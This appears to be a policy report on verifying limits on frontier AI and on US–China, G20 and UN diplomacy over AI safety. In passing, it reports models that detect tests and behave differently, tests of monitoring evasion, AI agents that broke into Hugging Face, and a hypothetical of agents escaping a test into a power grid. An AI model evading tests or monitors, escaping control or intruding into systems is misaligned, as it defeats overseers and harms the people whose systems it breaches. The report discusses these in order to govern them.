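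A threshold of 10²⁶ would already miss many leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than this, and many much less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a lower threshold, 10²⁵, poses a systemic risk. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶, and notes that regulators still rely on the figures companies give them.

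A compute threshold can help inspectors decide where to look first, but they would have to lower it often. Each reduction puts more data centres above the threshold and makes hidden ones harder to find. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular ability out of everyone's reach for ever. They think verification could instead ensure that governments understand the newest abilities and have time to prepare defences before those abilities spread.

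Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research. Checking these limits would probably be harder than checking limits on training, because a few people may be able to develop a good idea with only a small experiment.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

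A capability threshold applies once a model can do something dangerous, however little computation went into training it, so better algorithms don't weaken the threshold in the same way. Some companies' safety frameworks already specify such abilities, and testers can measure them by simulating much of an attack from start to finish, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes.

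Testing may come too late, because developers have to build at least a partly trained model before anyone can test it. By then it may already be dangerous, or a thief may have copied it. It is also hard for a developer to show that a model *can't* do something. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used it badly, or it may have detected the test and behaved differently.

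If a model passes a test, testers need a harder one to find its limits, and they are running out of harder tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this shortage undermines the way companies justify releasing their models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The funder Open Philanthropy has said that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them.

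In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which is easier to calculate. It measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and a lower loss is better. Companies would agree on a series of limits and not go below each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw serious drawbacks, mainly that later training can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

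OpenAI's own models show the problem. IT之家 gives the figures from Kaplan's article, where a higher score on the capability index means a more capable model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. This combination would be harder for developers to get around, but it would also give rival governments more to disagree about.

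### The campaign for red lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. In it, scientists and former politicians asked governments to agree on a short list of things that nobody should do with AI. CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the call. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories now include Pachocki and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

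The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the list to diplomats and scientists, but the campaign offers examples. Governments could ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and prohibit systems that copy themselves without permission or that people can't shut down. The campaign also suggests an independent body, modelled on the IAEA, to check compliance.

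Some of these lines would be much easier to verify than others. An inspector could watch a company shut down its models, although this would not prove that no copies were running elsewhere. But nuclear powers are unlikely to let foreigners examine their launch systems, so a ban on letting AI make launch decisions would depend mostly on trust.

The campaign hoped governments would endorse the first red lines in New Delhi in February 2026, define them at the Global Dialogue in July and start treaty negotiations by the end of the year. But the New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention risk, and the Dialogue had no negotiated outcome. By early December governments had not agreed on a list of red lines. The closest they came was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, whose supporters want an institution that can enable verification but have set no thresholds.

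The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at all six workshops they held, in five countries over six months: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That is useful for setting an agenda, but governments would still have to agree on exactly what to ban. The deadline was also very ambitious, given that the Council of Europe's negotiators took two years to write a convention with much weaker obligations.

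### What is ready, and what the parties would have to reveal

| | What the parties could verify | What they would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | The number and location of declared chips, through visits and cameras; some violations and incidents, through reports, interviews and whistleblowers | Data centre sites, chip purchases, accidents, access to staff |
| **Within a few years, if engineers start now** | Whether declared training matches the records; whether a test used the right model | Logs, code, data and models, ideally only to equipment that both sides trust |
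| **Only with new technology** | What each chip has done, without inspectors on site | Less to people, but the parties would have to trust the chips' designers and replace or adapt older chips |

Nobody has a reliable way to find small groups of hidden chips, so a rule that depended on finding them would be unsafe at any of these stages.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready yet, so governments don't have to wait for every device. An inspector who can enter a data centre and read the code doesn't need a special chip, but learns far more than the owner wants to share. The parties would therefore have to reveal more secrets under an agreement in 2027 than under one several years later.

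The locations of data centres are among the less sensitive details. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Verifying training, however, would require a company to declare its model weights, data and code, which a competitor could use directly. Baker and colleagues want these to stay inside secure computers that give inspectors little more than a pass or a fail.

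Even a company that cooperates with an inspection may not let the inspectors publish their evidence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An international inspectorate could face the same choice with every finding, since the evidence that would convince a rival government might also help that government's companies catch up.

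## Bringing in the United States and China, or going ahead without them

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading AI models, so any limit on those models needs the consent of at least one of the two governments. The American government rejects international control of AI but has started to make small agreements with China. The Chinese government wants global rules written at the UN, but it did not endorse the Seoul summit's text on severe risks. Other states have to decide which measures to delay until the United States and China agree and which to start without them.

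### How American policy changed

Under President Joe Biden, the United States helped to build the arrangements that his successor now criticises, without putting American companies under any outside authority. Vice President Kamala Harris attended the Bletchley Park summit. The Commerce Department founded a safety institute and hosted the first meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco in November 2024. American diplomats also led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

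Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, the United States refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris. In July the White House published an AI plan that promised to promote exports of American AI, oppose burdensome rules in international organisations and resist Chinese influence there. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and he repeated this there a year later.

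Trump made the same argument to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it.

### The American case

The administration's first reason is that the United States is ahead. A limit that applies equally to both countries sets the leader back more, and if China secretly broke the limit, the United States could lose its lead altogether. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who blames AI-based attacks on Chinese models, also thinks the best defense is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous For Major Military Actions'*. But in the best-documented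 attack of 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to defend itself.

The second reason is distrust of the UN. In the General Assembly, a country without a single AI developer has the same vote as the United States, and governments that use AI to censor and watch their citizens help write the texts. Americans can't vote out the head of an international agency who regulates badly, as they can a president. This is a serious objection to an agency that could license or forbid models. It is much weaker against the Scientific Panel, which can't recommend policy.

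Third, rules can delay useful products, and the people who would have benefited rarely know what they missed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in September 2026 that governments should regulate actual harm and leave hypothetical harm alone, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. By then, some harm had already occurred. Bessent responded to the Hugging Face break-in by holding OpenAI's management responsible. He said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but a victim in Kenya or Barbados would probably have to sue in an American court.

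Trump's remarks leave some room for an agreement. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to the Associated Press (2026), he also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In November he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks give little indication of what he would sign, but he has been consistently more willing to deal with Xi than to give the UN a role.

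### What China wants

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. In it, China called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. China supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control, and it opposed technological monopolies. It also backed UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI.

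China has kept to this position at the UN, where it led the 2024 resolution on capacity-building and voted to appoint the Scientific Panel. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. It is unclear how far that plan has advanced. At the Shanghai AI conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times. Those countries would be natural members, but the partnerships do not by themselves create an organisation with a charter and a budget.

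The Chinese case starts with representation, because most countries have no seat in the G7 or the network of safety institutes, and the UN is the obvious place to include them. China can also object to accepting safety rules from a government that restricts its supply of chips, since a limit on the most capable models would preserve the American lead. The Chinese government has also shown that it will regulate its own companies. Since August 2023 it has required developers of certain public chatbots and image generators to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms.

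Those domestic rules also give reason for doubt, because they require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". When a government calls for AI to be safe and under control, it can mean that AI should be politically obedient. China's emphasis on sovereignty could also help it refuse inspectors, and an organisation based in Shanghai could spread Chinese technology and standards. The United States openly uses AI exports for the same purpose, so this commercial motive would not be unique to China.

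China endorsed the general texts at the summits but neither of the texts from Seoul, perhaps because it avoids anything specific enough to check. But Britain had already excluded China from the talks on testing, so its absence from later work on testing is weak evidence of what it would have accepted.

Chinese state media also treat some safety measures as a form of American control. Business Standard reports that in late August or early September 2026 an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to dominate AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. A developer may have good security reasons for such a restriction, but Chinese officials who can't examine a model have to rely on other people's claims about its dangers.

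### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the wording and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The leaders could accept this fairly easily because neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, but without inspections neither can check whether the other is keeping to it.

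After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reports. When Xi visited Washington in September, they named it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry also confirmed the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

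An incident channel could prevent a mistake about who is to blame. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and get into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. Through the channel, American officials could quickly explain that a company had lost control of its agents and send details to help the Chinese side shut them out.

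For this to work, someone in Washington has to learn from the company about the escape, decide that it is serious enough and have the authority to tell a rival about it. Someone in Beijing then has to answer and believe the message, which can't be taken for granted. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

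Bessent said in September that the United States and China wanted to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and criminal hackers. On 10 November he said they also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

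Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the passage quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

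Even Bessent's account is ambiguous, because he first said that people should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, then spoke of "major" military actions. Under the broader version, a person would have to approve each shot fired by an automatic missile defence system, and there may not be time for that. Under the narrower one, a commander could approve an operation and then leave drones to choose their targets for hours. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

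| Subject | Written record | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use (November 2024) | Each government's summary of the meeting | No public means of checking it |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Statements by both governments | Meetings, but no published details on staffing or alerts by mid-November |
| People involved in military decisions (November 2026) | None; Bessent described it on television | No published definition of a "major" action |

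Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration covered nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but not AI, according to Ozimek (2026) in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. However, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that Trump said he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good.

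The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two governments can probably cooperate on accidents while competing over chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But they have not publicly discussed any limit on what their companies may build.

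### What other governments can do themselves

Middle powers, which have diplomatic or economic weight but do not lead in frontier AI, can pool their testing. Britain is the obvious centre for this. The Associated Press reports that its AI Security Institute has about eight times the yearly budget of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

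How much governments can test depends on who controls the model. Anyone can download and run open models, including the Chinese ones, without the developer's permission. Governments can buy access to most commercial models after release, but to test a model before release they need the company's help, and now they may also need Washington's. In September 2026 the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems, according to the Armenian news site Mitk (2026). Britain has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other government, so a new coalition could not expect better treatment.

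Emmanuel Macron concluded at the UN that every region should develop its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, promised an AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities. Auditing models costs far less than building a competitive one, so it is the more realistic aim for most middle powers.

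Governments can also make safety a condition of selling in their markets. Suppose a hypothetical AI company makes a profit of $80 million a year in each of ten small countries, and a thorough outside test costs it $100 million. If only one country demands the test, the company does better to leave that country. If all ten demand it and accept the same result, the company can spend $100 million to keep $800 million in profit. But if each insists on its own test, the total cost rises to $1 billion, and the company does better to leave all ten. Market access therefore gives small countries much more influence if they first agree on a common standard.

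The condition can cover a company's conduct as well as its product. For example, a government could refuse to buy from a developer that hides serious incidents in its internal tests.

Governments that make the threat could lose access to the best models. They would be more credible if they had alternatives, such as models from France's Mistral or open models they could run themselves. They might also face retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The European Union could withstand such measures better than Norway or Kenya.

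Finally, a coalition can leave its text open, so that a country can easily join later if its government changes its mind or loses an election. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late, and the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control gained about ten countries in two months, bringing the total to 32. The United States reversed its policy within weeks of a change of president and could do so again. Countries that join late are more likely to accept technical rules if the founders have used existing international standards where possible and let outsiders comment on the drafts.

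### The G20's record on AI

Britain plans to try several of these methods through the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The group includes the United States, China, India and Russia, and it decides by consensus.

The G20's texts on AI, like those of the AI summits, have followed the host's interests. The principles adopted under Japan in 2019 concern human rights, transparency and safety. Under Brazil, ministers discussed using AI to support sustainable development and reduce inequality, according to a G20 ministerial declaration (2024). The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) records that South Africa's task force on AI referred to the Global Digital Compact and wanted developing countries to take a meaningful part in governance.

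The United States boycotted the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, mainly because of a dispute with South Africa unrelated to AI. Most of the other members adopted a declaration anyway. The G20 can therefore produce a declaration without the United States, but such a declaration does little to restrain American companies.

The Trump administration took over the G20 presidency and used it to win support for its own approach. In September 2026 all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which leaders are due to adopt in Miami in December. Ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and to consider what is lost by delaying a technology, and they called on members to preserve national sovereignty in governing technology. In the accompanying G20 ministerial statement (2026), they also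 supported better methods of measuring AI.

The text of the principles is milder than news reports suggested when they described it as a call to avoid new AI regulators. Ministers agreed to focus new regulation on matters that existing laws can't adequately address. A British negotiator could argue that agents escaping their developer's control are such a matter. The principles also support international technical standards, as long as companies can meet them in different ways. They would not rule out an agreement on how to test models, even if the Americans who wrote them intended something else.

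### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives his four principles. Britain has not published a draft, so the other columns below show how negotiators might make each principle specific and what obstacles they would face.

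| Principle | A definite promise it could contain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can notice problems and step in | Developers show that they can stop every running copy of a model | Present methods may fail on more capable models |
| **Transparency:** developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Developers warn affected governments within 24 hours | Governments have no common definition of a serious incident |
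| **Independent checks:** experts can verify that developers manage the risks | Outside evaluators test models before release | Washington may delay foreign access |
| **Public benefit:** AI serves science and medicine and stays away from bad actors | Developers restrict access to the most dangerous abilities | Restrictions can also block defenders and poorer countries |

The first principle may be impossible to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A realistic standard could require developers to measure how well their controls work and publish the results. To guarantee control, governments would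 also need developers to withhold any model that failed the test, which is a much bigger demand.

Before the Miami summit, the institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. British officials then plan private talks in Miami, where AI is not expected to have its own session. The leaders' negotiators, known as sherpas, usually settle the outline of a G20 agreement at meetings in December or January and in March, according to Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa who helped prepare the Bletchley Park summit. The Greek site enikos.gr, which reports this schedule from an analysis by Politico, describes a plan in two stages:

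1. Governments agree on technical standards, many of which already exist in draft. The companies would largely supervise themselves.
2. Governments seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

The first stage could succeed without settling much, because the companies would be assessing their own work, as they do under the Seoul commitments. This stage would still help if the standards made the companies' reports comparable and gave independent testers a common method. In the second stage, a government could require a company to accept a bad result.

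Burnham needs the consent of Washington and Beijing, the cooperation of the companies and the support of the other members to carry out the whole plan. He has little to offer the Americans that they don't already have. Britain also depends on them for early access to models and for a partnership on military AI, which Burnham was due to announce in September, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Burnham's government fears signing formal agreements too soon could alienate the White House, Mitk reports. But waiting is also risky. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the EU could push Britain aside.

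China might be easier to persuade on the principles, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control, but harder to persuade on outside checks. Chinese officials may ask for access to chips or models in return, and Britain can't provide either without the United States.

Burnham hopes leaders will approve safeguards in November 2027, even though he told MPs that would be too late to agree on them. He and his staff worked out the four principles over the weekend before he presented them, according to enikos.gr. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thinks they need much more work. A Labour MP complained that the Chinese and US governments had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Britain could answer that complaint within weeks by publishing one specific proposal, such as a deadline for reporting incidents.

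The Compact is modelled on Gordon Brown's 2009 G20 summit in London, where leaders agreed on a response to the financial crisis. But that crisis was already hurting nearly every member, and the American government wanted a deal. Burnham has to persuade governments to act before a comparable disaster. People involved in the British plans talk of a "coalition of the willing" that could start without some members, which would make the Compact less dependent on Trump but also less like a G20 agreement.

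### Great powers first or a coalition first

Nuclear diplomacy shows how quickly the great powers can act once they want an agreement. In July 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow and negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks. More than 100 other states signed it. France and China refused and tested weapons in the atmosphere for years afterwards. They did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature.

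Canada and other middle powers wrote the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China, and more than 160 states eventually joined. The ban did much good without the great powers because many of its members had laid, made or stored mines. But a coalition's rule is hard to keep when a dangerous neighbour doesn't follow it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

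For limits on training, AI is closer to the nuclear case. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a coalition without them would mostly be limiting models that its members can't build. Only Washington and Beijing can settle the question, and neither has publicly proposed such limits to the other. Their talks are still worth having, because a working channel for reporting incidents would give them some practice in sharing bad news. The danger is that they agree on what protects the two of them and leave everyone else uninformed. Much of the progress has also come from meetings between Trump and Xi, so it may not last after they leave office.

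A coalition can set up incident reporting, common tests and shared terms for buying AI without waiting for the United States and China, and each of these would be useful even if neither ever joined. Australia could warn Kenya about an AI agent that had got into an Australian health database, and both could refuse to buy from a developer that concealed such incidents. These arrangements would also give the coalition something ready to offer if an accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing.

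The coalition should still consult both governments on the details. If it defines a serious incident differently from the US–China channel, a company might have to report the same escape in two incompatible ways, and each government would have an excuse to ignore the other system. Britain talks regularly to Washington and will chair a group that includes Beijing, so it is well placed to align the definitions, and it can start without a signed Compact.

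## Judging what the summits and UN processes have achieved

The AI summits have no secretariat to check whether participants keep their promises. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies, researchers and campaign groups, committed to tracking what each summit agreed and how much of it the signatories have carried out. This record would be useful, but a kept promise is weak evidence of a summit's influence if the government or company would have done the same thing anyway.

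### What would have happened anyway

The summits and UN processes can have three kinds of result. Outputs are the texts a meeting adopts and the bodies it creates. Changes in conduct are what governments and companies then do differently, such as passing a law, testing a model or publishing a document. Effects on risk are the accidents and attacks that these changes prevent or make less damaging.

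Outputs are the easiest to trace, because there is usually a record of who proposed a body and when governments agreed to it. If the body already had staff or money before the meeting, someone would probably have created it without the meeting.

It is harder to judge whether an agreement has changed how governments behave. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem with a school board member who finds that orchestras whose rehearsals were cut by 75% make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose which promises to make, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they chose easy ones. Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement's "depth", the extent to which it requires states to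 depart from what they would have done without it. As a rough baseline, they suggest either the situation when states signed or the trend before that.

Researchers have used both trends and interviews to judge health agreements. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compares cigarette consumption after governments adopted the tobacco treaty with a forecast based on earlier years. It found no evidence that the treaty had sped up the worldwide fall in consumption. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* draws on interviews in four rich countries, held 11 months and four years after the adoption of a code on recruiting foreign health workers. Both times, most of the people interviewed said the code had caused no significant change in policy. Researchers could use interviews for AI too, by asking the people who wrote a company's safety framework when they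 began and why.

To measure an agreement's effect on risk, governments would need incident counts from before and after it, adjusted for how much more capable the models had become. They don't have these counts, partly because they have not agreed on what an incident is.

### Five outcomes traced back

| Outcome | Link to a meeting | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Strong for their network, partial for the institutes | Britain would probably still have had a testing team |
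| International AI Safety Report | Strong | Similar reviews, but probably without advisers from 30 governments |
| Company safety frameworks | Strong for several published near the deadline | A few leading developers would have had one |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Strong, but to UN negotiations and not the summits | Neither body |
| Laws that draw on summit texts | Indirect | The EU would still have regulated frontier models |

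Britain had set up a taskforce to study frontier models months before the Bletchley Park summit, and turned it into the first institute. The summit's effect on the United States is less clear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the United States issued its executive order on AI just before the summit. The summit may have served as a deadline, but the White House had been working on the order for months. The network, however, came directly from an agreement in Seoul.

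The evidence linking the Safety Report to the summit is very strong. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* shows that Sunak announced the report on the summit's second day and that Yoshua Bengio had already agreed to lead it.

Company frameworks are only partly an achievement of the Seoul summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. DeepMind published its own only four days before the summit, so the approaching meeting may have led it to publish sooner. The summit spread the practice to other companies, but it could account for at most nine of the 12 frameworks that existed by November 2025, or ten if DeepMind's is included.

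The summits are linked to law mostly by those safety frameworks. Velasco and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had built on the summit commitments. The code was still a draft then, and the AI Act required companies to reduce systemic risks in any case, so the summits can only have influenced how the code describes that work. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Seoul summit had helped make such frameworks normal, but so had the companies that wrote the first ones.

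There is little evidence on whether the summits and UN processes have reduced risk. The best evidence comes from the work of the American and British AI institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in its products, which it then fixed. Each fix presumably made an attack a little harder. But OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face, even though the company had signed the Seoul commitments.

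Incident figures don't settle the question either. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). But reports may have risen because victims got better at spotting such attacks, and there might have been even more attacks without the institutes' work.

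### Research on whether treaties work

The largest test of whether treaties work had discouraging results. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined existing statistical studies of treaties between more than two countries. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus. The team converted every result to a common statistical scale to compare effects on things as different as trade and child labour.

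Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security), the combined studies showed no significant effect. Some treaties may have done harm; child labour, for example, rose among countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

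The team also found that, among treaties outside trade and finance, those with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties from smaller negotiations, and those negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD, seemed to have larger effects, while treaties from UN agencies had no measurable effect. The effects were largest around the time of signing and shrank or vanished once a treaty had been ratified and come into force. Poirier thinks the negotiating itself, with its publicity and contact between officials, may therefore matter more than the law that follows.

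Most of these findings are discouraging for AI diplomacy, which relies heavily on transparency, has almost no penalties and often involves the whole UN. The finding about signing is more encouraging, because if most of the benefit comes from negotiating, a declaration could provide some of it without ratification. This is a guess, since the study did not cover declarations.

The study covers only treaties whose effects had already been measured, a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 that exist. (Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes it as an analysis of all 250,000.) A treaty can also succeed even when the average result for its field is poor. The Earth.Org article credits the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, with phasing out 98% of the substances that damage the ozone layer. And governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would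 make enforcement look more effective than it is.

An older dispute lies behind the finding on enforcement. In the 1990s, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their agreements without the threat of punishment. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and proposed help and openness as the remedy. Downs and colleagues replied that this holds for shallow agreements. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each punishes cheating by returning to high tariffs. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if the punishment lasts two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts deepen.

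Both sides are probably right about different parts of AI policy. A country that fails to report an incident because it has no one to investigate it needs help more than punishment. But openness alone is unlikely to keep countries complying with a deep agreement, such as a limit on training the most capable models.

### Scoring promises at the G7

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored summit promises every year since 1996. Its volunteers choose some of the commitments, look for public evidence of what each member did after the summit, and award +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or doing the opposite. They then convert the average to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50%.

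The group assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and found average compliance of 80% (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*). One commitment was to sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI. Six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) scored +1 on it, while Japan and the United States scored 0, for an average of 0.75, or 88%. A pledge to use AI in energy systems got the same score.

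Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, puts average compliance with the G7's AI promises since 2018 at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise. The evidence for this is thin, because the 92% is based on assessments of only four of the 127 commitments on AI and quantum technology. Even without the 70 made in 2025, which were too recent to judge, that is four out of 57. One of the four, which scored 100%, was only a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI".

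A larger sample looks less flattering. *G7 France* gives an average of 74% for 22 commitments on digital subjects, slightly below the overall figure.

The scores take no account of how hard a promise is to keep, which is the same weakness as in the orchestra story. A member that was already funding AI programmes for small businesses could score +1 by carrying on. The lowest score at Kananaskis, 31%, went to one of the more specific promises, which was to draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. No member fully kept that promise.

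The university scores the G20 in the same way, but the group has produced little on AI to assess. Of the 195 commitments the G20 made in Johannesburg in 2025, Kirton counts five on AI, most of them unambitious.

### How long other agreements took

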